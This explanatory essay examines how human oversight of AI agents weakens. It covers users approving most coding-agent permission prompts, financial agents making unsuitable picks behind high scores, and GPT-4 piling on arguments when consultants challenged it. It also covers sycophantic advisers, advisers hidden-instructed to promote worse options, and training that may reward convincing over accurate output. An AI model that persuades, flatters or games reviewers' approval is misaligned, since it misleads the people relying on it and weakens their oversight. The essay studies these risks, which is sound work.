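Rejecting a recommendation creates work, because somebody then has to decide what to do instead. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors into some of them. Half of the workers only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct value for any they marked wrong.

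The workers who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures wrong. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the other group. In signal detection terms, the extra effort mainly raised their criterion for marking a figure wrong. The effect was small, but the correction took only a few keystrokes. Working out a better purchase order takes longer, so the effect on buyers could be larger.

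Two other results fit less well with the rule that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Some workers saw three correct figures first, and others saw three wrong ones. This should have changed their estimates of the flaw rate, but it made no difference to how they treated the remaining seven figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect either. The workers may not have noticed the early errors, since nobody told them which figures were wrong, and the bonus was only £0.75.

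They may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise some flaws, in which case paying them to look harder would not help much. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

#### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, bases a formal model on the same trade-off between effort and accuracy. A recruiter in the model sees an AI system's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or make an effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and making the effort subtracts C. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's assessment, lies between C and 1 − C.

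Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI gives a candidate an 85% chance of being good, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If a more precise AI raises that chance to 95%, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 5% of the time. The recruiter is better off because the saved effort outweighs the lost accuracy, but the employer gets a worse decision. Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise AI can make the combined decisions less accurate in this way.

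To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The résumés came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skill, so there was a right answer for each candidate. Some recruiters worked without AI. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the others had AI advice that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI and were less likely to follow its advice automatically. The recruiters with the 75% AI also improved as they went.

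The effect on accuracy is much less convincing. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The worse AI's advantage was clearer on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but even that was barely statistically significant. Recruiters with the 85% AI must also have rejected much of its good advice, since following it blindly would have raised their accuracy by more than ten points.

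So the experiment is better evidence that people make less effort when they believe an AI is good than that more effort would have improved their decisions. As Collins points out, the descriptions of the AI that recruiters heard differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure, so it isn't clear which difference they reacted to. The recruiters also heard these descriptions at the start, so the results don't establish that a buyer whose belief in an agent grows over months would respond in the same way, though that is possible.

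### Routine approvals in a coding agent

Coding agents provide far more data on repeated approvals. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these permission prompts. It reported that users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

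An approval rate of 97% does not show how many harmful commands users caught. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code, but the increase does not show whether users caught fewer harmful commands.

The contrast with plans is more informative, because users of the same product respond very differently depending on what they are asked to approve. But people have more reason to read a plan closely, since it covers a whole task, which makes a mistake in it matter more, and they can compare it with what they wanted. They may also reject a plan that has no flaws because they prefer another approach.

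Users also regard planning as their part of the job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and attributed about 70% of planning decisions to users, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent. Checking one plan therefore takes less work than checking the actions that follow from it, and the user is better equipped to do it.

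Many users gave approval in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing the agent to run some commands without asking. Most of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. In those sessions, users could still notice a mistake while watching the agent or reviewing its work, but they could not stop it at a permission prompt.

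### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how many harmful commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

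Testers rejected the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the sample size, the margin of error runs from about 12% to 16%. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people and may not show that individuals became less careful during a session. Suppose 17% of testers read every prompt and always catch the command, while the rest read nothing. Careful readers work more slowly, so they may make up a smaller share of those who get through 50 prompts in a session. If they make up only 5% of that group, the catch rate will fall from 17% to 5% without anyone becoming less careful. Planting the command at a random point would not completely solve this problem, because only testers who reached the 50th prompt could be in the later group.

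Anthropic does not report how many testers were in that group. If there were 100 and five caught the command, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%. That range is below the early rate, so chance would be unlikely to explain the whole decline, but a difference between the two groups of testers could.

The low overall catch rate is harder to dismiss, although the rate may differ among developers at work. Having no code of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for its own automated check, which stopped 89% of the same commands, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

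The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. People evidently approve some harmful actions in their own projects too. However, these sessions already looked suspicious, and the figure doesn't show whether users became less careful over time.

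A single dangerous command also stands out from the prompts before it, whereas an agent's twentieth over-order looks much like the previous nineteen. But a recurring flaw gives the reviewer many chances to catch it. If every reviewer had an independent 5% chance of catching it each time, 64% of them would catch it at least once in 20 appearances. If instead 5% of reviewers read everything and the others read nothing, only 5% would ever catch it.

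### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more autonomy but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that repeated approvals do not only make people less careful. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

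Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be an improvement, since watching for problems may catch more of them than clicking through prompts.

But interruptions are a poor measure of how many flaws users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users of all kinds, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they would supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. They also have more need to interrupt, because users who approve each step can refuse one instead. *AI agents are thriving in software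 development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the news site The Decoder, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that the experienced people in it were unusually heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

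Less intervention can also be justified. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

A survey of 203 users of coding agents gives less support to the idea that people replace approvals with other kinds of supervision (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Users who gave their agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey did not test whether they interrupted their agents more, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding.

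Developers who said they carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to files were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without close review.

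Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security incident, privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Better-informed developers may be more honest about their habits, but the result does not suggest that general warnings about agents keep people checking.

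Some developers say they check less over time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee felt that careful approval defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many requests to review them all. These are people's recollections of their own behaviour, and nobody measured how often they caught bad requests. Few people have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the true share may be higher.

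The same practitioners relaxed more about some requests than others. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This fits the cost-of-checking rule, because these requests could cause the greatest losses or seem most likely to be flawed. Such selective checking offers little protection against an agent that orders slightly too much stock every week, since each order is familiar and a mistake in any one of them does little harm.

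## How the agent's output and training encourage acceptance

Reviewers who check as carefully as ever can still accept flawed recommendations more often if the flaws become harder to see. This can happen when the agent's output gets worse but looks as good as before, or when the agent answers a reviewer's doubts with more arguments. Training may strengthen both tendencies if it rewards agents for output that people approve of.

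### Scores that stay high when advice is bad

Managers often judge an agent by a dashboard score that may not reflect the problem. For example, if a retailer tracks how often customers find an item in stock, an agent that over-orders would improve that figure while filling the warehouse with goods that nobody buys.

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in financial advice. They replayed dialogues from ten investors, with 23 decisions each, through agents built on seven language models. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news, then recommended three to five stocks from a list of ten. Each agent went through every dialogue twice, once with correct data and once with data the researchers had corrupted. The corrupted data reversed the 1-to-5 risk scores (r became 6 − r), so the most speculative stocks appeared safest. Altered volatility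 figures and misleading headlines supported the false scores.

The researchers measured quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for ranked lists. Experts' rankings give each stock a relevance grade, and a stock in position k of the agent's list contributes

grade / log₂(k + 1)

to a total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. A list with grades of 3, 2 and 1 has a total of 4.76. If the agent replaces the first stock with a speculative one that also has a grade of 3, the total is still 4.76, even if the investor asked for low risk. The grades were the same for every investor, so the score could not show whether a stock suited the person receiving the advice.

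With corrupted data, the seven models' quality scores averaged 99–125% of their scores with correct data. Yet 65–93% of their responses included at least one stock too risky for the investor's stated tolerance. When the researchers graded unsuitable stocks as zero, the scores dropped to 51–74% of their level with correct data.

Bad data caused only part of this. Even with correct data, between 46% and 78% of responses included at least one unsuitable stock, so the score did not reflect many unsuitable recommendations. The agents had only ten stocks to choose from, and investors' stated risk tolerance often differed from the risks they actually took.

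"Drift" in the paper's title means the difference between the two versions of a dialogue, not a rise over time. In 69 of the 70 investor-model pairings, the first unsuitable stock appeared in the first corrupted response. Although the experiment shows what a common score can miss, no people reviewed the advice, so it doesn't show what a reviewer would have accepted.

The agents' explanations would have given a reviewer little help. In 1,563 responses based on corrupted data, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data were reliable. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, described high-risk stocks in reassuring terms 14% of the time, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 69% of the time. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues think the more capable models followed their data more faithfully. If so, a more capable agent with a faulty stock database could write a more convincing case for the wrong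 order.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A user who doubts an answer may ask again and trust it more if the second answer matches. But *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found that repeated answers can remain similar while their accuracy collapses. On each of 100 turns, a simulated user reported changes, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. The model had to work from the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, with no indication of which were wrong.

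The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were as follows.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of answers that were right | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similarity in wording between repeated attempts | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency: how often repeated attempts gave the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: absence of contradictions between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

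Between turns 6 and 15 of these conversations, two attempts at the same question became more likely to match, while accuracy halved. This consistency eventually fell, but only after most of the accuracy was gone. Near the end, two attempts matched 64% of the time, although only about 8% of answers were right. Even if every right answer had produced a match, at least seven in eight matches would have been on a wrong answer.

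The three models that Şenol tested answered only 10% to 14% of questions correctly over the last 80 turns even when the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions do not explain the collapse. When the models received a verified summary of the current stock or budget instead of the full conversation, they answered 82% to 86% correctly. The summary was shorter, contained no earlier mistakes and gave the correct current figures, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. But a separate experiment with short maths problems varied only whether the model saw its own earlier replies, and seeing them reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%.

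These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which could probably keep track of a warehouse for longer. Şenol left out one stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well on the hardest questions. The stability figures come only from GPT-4o-mini. Still, any agent that builds on an early mistake can produce later recommendations that all agree with one another, and a reviewer who checks only for consistency will find nothing wrong.

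People use other unreliable signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users treated fluent wording or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. In another study, developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The amount of finished work can mislead in the same way. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. A manager who rewarded completed work would therefore have favoured the less careful participants. This pattern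 is only suggestive, because the study was small and participants chose how much to delegate.

### Doubt that brings more argument

A reviewer who notices a problem will often ask the agent about it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick studied such exchanges between Boston Consulting Group consultants and GPT-4, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check its answers.

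When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that supported it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their observations and promised to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, friendly language and claims about its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sometimes produced large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm the user.

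The apologies may be especially misleading. If a buyer objects that an order ignores current stock, and the agent replies "You are correct in your assessment" and gives a new calculation, the buyer may feel that the agent has dealt with the objection. But if the new calculation ends with the same order, the agent hasn't corrected the error and the buyer has more text to check.

The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded than of how much harm its responses did, because classifying its arguments doesn't measure how often they led consultants to accept a wrong answer. Many of the prompts also asked for clarification or justification, and asking GPT-4 to justify a recommendation naturally produces arguments for it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check the answers.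 GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may back down more readily.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that argument changes decisions. In them, conversations with an AI adviser changed far more answers than one-line hints did.

How much a reviewer should learn from an agent's defence depends on what the agent would have done if it had been wrong. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that an order is flawed and challenges the agent. If the agent defends sound and flawed orders equally often, its defence is no evidence either way, and the buyer should still think the chance is 50%. If it defends 95% of sound orders but withdraws half of the flawed ones, a defence should lower the buyer's estimate to

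(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

A buyer who has never seen the agent withdraw an order has little reason to be reassured when it defends one, even with many figures. The agent's withdrawals are equally uninformative if it gives way to every objection.

### Agents that repeat the user's errors

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It encourages acceptance because people find it hard to spot a flaw that matches what they already believed.

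In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their importance in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. Judged against experts' rankings, the first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items. People who started with worse rankings received worse advice, and each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations.

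People also did worse when the model repeated their errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, final accuracy was about 0.09 lower when the model repeated all of a person's wrong items than when it repeated none. The researchers observed this repetition but did not control it, so some of the difference may have other causes, such as situations that were difficult for both the person and the model. They describe their results as preliminary.

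Koyuturk and colleagues point out that words already in a conversation become more likely to appear in the model's next reply, so the model's replies may not reflect a tendency to please users. This could also help explain why GPT-4 kept to its first recommendation with the consultants, and why GPT-4o-mini built on its own mistakes about the warehouse. In each case, the model's later output stayed close to what the user or the model had already written.

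Sycophancy also spoils agreement as a test of an adviser's quality. In the earlier example with independent errors, a user who was right 80% of the time agreed with a 90% accurate agent on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%. But suppose the weaker agent copies the user's answer half of the time. It will then agree on

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 78%

of questions, more often than the better agent does. Its accuracy will be only 70%, and even that is higher than before because the user it copies is usually right. A user who judges the two agents by agreement will prefer the worse one.

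A buyer's own estimate is therefore a useful check only if the agent makes its recommendation before seeing it. If the buyer writes "I was thinking of 400 units, what do you recommend?", a reply of 400 is weak confirmation.

Teaching people about the problem helped only a little. Some participants learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while others received general advice on prompting. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to put the first group's wrong items in the positions those participants had chosen, but it was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its recommendations.

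### Advice that people present as their own judgement

An agent's influence can be hard to find afterwards, even in experts' work. Anthropic tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of whether one thing causes another (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). The specialists used a coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

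The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) required four decisions on method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each decision. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flips.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side often changed it, and were 53 percentage points more likely to do so when the agent favoured the other option. The agent's preference had an estimated effect of 17 percentage points on the final recommendation to expand or end the programme, but this was not quite statistically significant.

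When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been persuaded and given their reasons sincerely. But a manager who asks buyers to explain their approvals, to check that they think for themselves, could hear the agent's reasoning repeated and be unable to tell.

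Both options were reasonable, so these experts were not accepting flawed recommendations, and they might have resisted a clear mistake. The agent may also have improved their work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, gives the share of analyses with severe flaws as 6% with the agent and 55% without it. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. An agent that prevents many errors can still make decisions its user was supposed to make, and good results on the rest of the work give the user more reason to let it.

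### When approvals become training signals

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. In the usual method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. This training improves a model only to the extent that people can recognise good output.

Researchers had identified this danger before agents came into wide use. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model's output more convincing to people without making it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a related analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training a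 model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

More recent work suggests that users' ratings are still a poor guide to the quality of advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on financial and emotional decisions. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and these two multiplied the odds of participants preferring a worse option by five to eight. Yet in the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful. Ratings this high would give a developer little warning of the bad advice, and training on them would reward it nearly as much as good advice.

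Mitchell and colleagues propose that approvals of agents' actions could create a feedback loop. In this loop, tired or inattentive reviewers approve fluent output, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then leads the agents to produce more of it. Later plans become easier to skim and harder to question, so reviewers approve even more. They call the loop "potential" and present no data of their own, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

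| Step | What evidence supports | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive reviewers approve fluent output | Testers who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands; users mistake fluency for accuracy | That fatigue caused the testers' low catch rate, and that fluent output makes it worse |
| Developers count approvals as successes | Developers often evaluate agents by task completion and user disapproval | How far they train agents on routine approvals |
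| Training makes easily approved output more common | Human feedback can favour convincing and agreeable answers | That approvals of agents' actions have the same effect |
| Reviewers find later output harder to question | Training can make output more convincing without making it more accurate | That the effect grows through repeated rounds of use and training |

A short calculation shows why poor review would matter if developers did train on approvals. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each approved recommendation and 0 for each rejected one. With H as the share of flawed recommendations that reviewers reject and F as the share of sound ones that they reject, a sound recommendation earns more than a flawed one by an average of

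(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

For the purchasing staff, this advantage, the agent's reward for being right, falls from 0.60 − 0.056 = 0.54 in week 1 to 0.10 − 0.022 = 0.08 in week 20, or about one-seventh as much. If a confident summary raises the approval rate by ten percentage points in week 20, the agent gains more from writing confidently than from ordering the right amount of stock.

A company could produce a similar effect without any training. Suppose it tests two versions of an agent that are both wrong 10% of the time. One writes plain explanations, which let the staff review as well as they did in week 1. The other writes polished explanations, which make them review only as well as they did in week 20. The staff approve 89% of the plain version's recommendations and 97% of the polished version's, so a company that keeps the version with more approvals will choose the polished one.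 If the staff still caught only 10% of flawed recommendations, the company would choose the polished version even if all its recommendations were flawed, because the staff would approve 90% of them.

This kind of selection could raise acceptance even among reviewers who never tire. They would check the same way as before, but the output of each new version of the agent would contain fewer noticeable flaws.

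Some features of real training work against the loop. Developers can reward agents for results that do not depend on a reviewer's opinion, such as whether stock sold. They can also replace human ratings with ratings from another AI system. Mitchell and colleagues object that this makes human feedback less able to correct a model, but it would also reduce the influence of tired reviewers' approvals. The AI rater might still give fluent output higher ratings.

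Developers can also reverse a change they notice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. A gradual shift towards plans that leave out awkward details would be harder to notice than such flattery, and many users might welcome it.

An experiment could test the loop by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from reviewers at the end of long sessions. A new group of rested reviewers would then look for the same kinds of flaws in both agents' output. If they caught fewer in the output of the agent trained by tired reviewers, and the gap widened after another round of training, the result would directly support the loop.

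## How an organisation comes to treat a known flaw as normal

Reviewers sometimes recognise a flaw and approve the recommendation anyway because their organisation has decided that the flaw is acceptable. For example, a purchasing team might know that its agent orders too many garden chairs but have a written rule that treats the excess as seasonal stock. Even if its buyers open every order, notice the excess and apply the rule correctly, the company will still buy chairs it can't sell.

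The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People in a group that has normalised a flaw may check as much as ever, but against a standard that now allows the flaw, whereas a complacent individual checks less against the same standard.

When a company comes to treat flawed orders as acceptable, its own figures can fail to show the drift. In week 20, the purchasing staff catch 1 of the agent's 10 flawed orders. If the company has by then decided that eight of the ten are within tolerance, and the one the staff caught is among the other two, it will count two flawed orders and one catch, and report a catch rate of 50%. That is close to the 60% of week 1, although a competent outsider would still reject all ten orders.

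### From anomaly to precedent

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Engineers at NASA had known for years that gas was eroding these rings, which the design did not allow for.

In Vaughan's account, NASA and its contractor went through the same steps each time:

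1. Engineers found an anomaly and formally acknowledged it as a possible danger.
2. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage.
3. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the next flight went ahead.
4. The shuttle came back safely.
5. When erosion appeared again, engineers compared it with the damage that earlier flights had survived, and no longer with the original specification.

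The last step makes the process cumulative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on a later shuttle accident, calls the first acceptance a turning point because it set a precedent for living with the flaw instead of removing it. The report compares NASA's record of past damage to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

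A purchasing rule can stretch in the same way. Suppose a team allows eight weeks' stock of a slow-moving item, and lets buyers approve an order up to 10% larger than the largest one that has caused no trouble. After eight such increases, the limit is

8 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 17 weeks

No buyer has broken the rule or approved a large jump. A new buyer who learns the job from last month's orders will think 17 weeks is normal.

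People at NASA also followed their rules, which included procedures for setting a requirement aside. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings and kept flying instead of stopping to redesign the joint. At one point NASA made the O-ring erosion a launch constraint, a formal status that bars a flight until someone resolves the problem or lifts the constraint. Records that the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined in 1986 show that managers lifted it for five flights in a row, ending with the flight before Challenger's. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the two accidents, Vaughan writes that NASA staff were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to make a mission safe.

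Vaughan also explains why competent engineers were not alarmed. After a flight with erosion, the next flights often had little or none, which persuaded the engineers they had fixed the problem. Damage outside the usual range seemed to come from freak conditions. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. Engineers found after the flight that gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary one. They realised they needed data on cold and erosion, but the work had low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. Erosion within the usual range had become so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

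Cold weather returned a year later, and on the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. Thirty-four people discussed this by telephone for two and a half hours. NASA's managers normally required engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but this time they expected them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers couldn't, because nobody had done the tests. Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection.

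So the earlier decisions to accept erosion had also removed the evidence that could have overturned them. A company that classes surplus chairs as seasonal stock may similarly stop recording how long they stay in the warehouse, so a buyer who objects two years later would have no figures to support the objection.

#### A second shuttle

In 2003, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam from the same part of the fuel tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visual evidence. The shuttle's heat-protection tiles often needed replacing after a flight, and NASA had budgeted for this from the beginning, so managers came to see foam damage as a maintenance cost. After a large piece struck one of the boosters in October 2002, they gave the event a lower classification than earlier foam losses and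 postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

If a company budgets 2% of its spending for unsold stock, an AI purchasing agent that wastes 2% on such stock causes no overspend, and nobody has to explain the loss.

The Columbia investigators found nearly the same history behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents. This supports Vaughan's theory less than an independent comparison would, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes the comparison, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The similarities may be real, but the same person identified them in both cases, and both cases come from one agency.

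#### Did they know they were gambling?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared flying despite known problems to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a player knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers judged each flight safe.

NASA's treatment of other faults supports the Board. The agency stopped flights, sometimes for months, to repair wiring and other parts whose failure would clearly destroy a shuttle. If managers had been willing to take any risk to keep to the schedule, they would presumably have flown with those faults too. But the distinction does not excuse everyone, because the Thiokol engineers saw the danger that night and their managers overruled them.

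NASA normalised faults that were ambiguous and easy to live with. That description fits many AI agents' flaws better than a rocket's. If an agent ordered a thousand times too many chairs, somebody would stop it at once, but three weeks' excess stock is easy to explain and costs little to store.

### What a run of successes proves

Challenger's was the 25th shuttle launch. The previous 24 had all returned, which managers took as evidence that the shuttle was safe. It was some evidence, but very little. If the probability of losing a shuttle is p on every flight, the probability of n safe flights in a row is

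(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 flights, p is 11.7%, or more than one loss in every nine flights. The table gives p for other runs, and the chance of each run if the true failure rate were 2%.

| Flights without a loss | Highest failure rate compatible with the run | Chance of the run at a 2% failure rate |
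|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 24 (before Challenger) | 12% | 62% |
| 87 (between Challenger and Columbia) | 3.4% | 17% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At a failure rate of 2%, a programme would probably complete 24 flights without a loss. Even 87 safe flights in a row would not be very surprising. Up to and including Columbia's last flight, NASA lost two shuttles in 113 launches, or 1.8%.

The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, which makes the record look even better than it should. Flights in mild weather are weak evidence about the risk of a launch in the cold. Similarly, an agent that has performed well through two years of steady demand has not been tested in a recession, and a buyer who cites those two years is relying on steady demand that may not last.

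The flights also provided evidence against the joint, because erosion kept appearing. A near miss, an event that could have ended badly but by chance did not, contains good news and bad news, and the bad news is often stronger. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a purchasing agent is sound or that its forecasts are faulty. A sound agent would over-order heaters in 5% of months, and the company would always manage to sell the surplus. A faulty one would over-order in 30% of months, and one in five of those over-orders would end in a large loss. This month the agent orders far too many heaters, but an unexpected cold spell clears them. The probability of such a month is 5% with a sound agent and 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% with a faulty one, so the chance that the agent is faulty rises from 50% to

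0.24 / (0.24 + 0.05) ≈ 83%

A manager who records only that the month ended without a loss will reach the opposite conclusion. A month without a loss is certain with a sound agent and 94% likely with a faulty one, so the estimated probability that the agent is faulty falls slightly, to 48%. Both calculations use Bayes' rule correctly, but this one leaves out the over-order.

#### Lucky escapes as successes

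People tend to leave out the bad news when they judge a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Participants read one of three versions, in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed from both. Because equally poor decisions could lead to a near miss or a failure, the ratings largely reflected the manager's luck.

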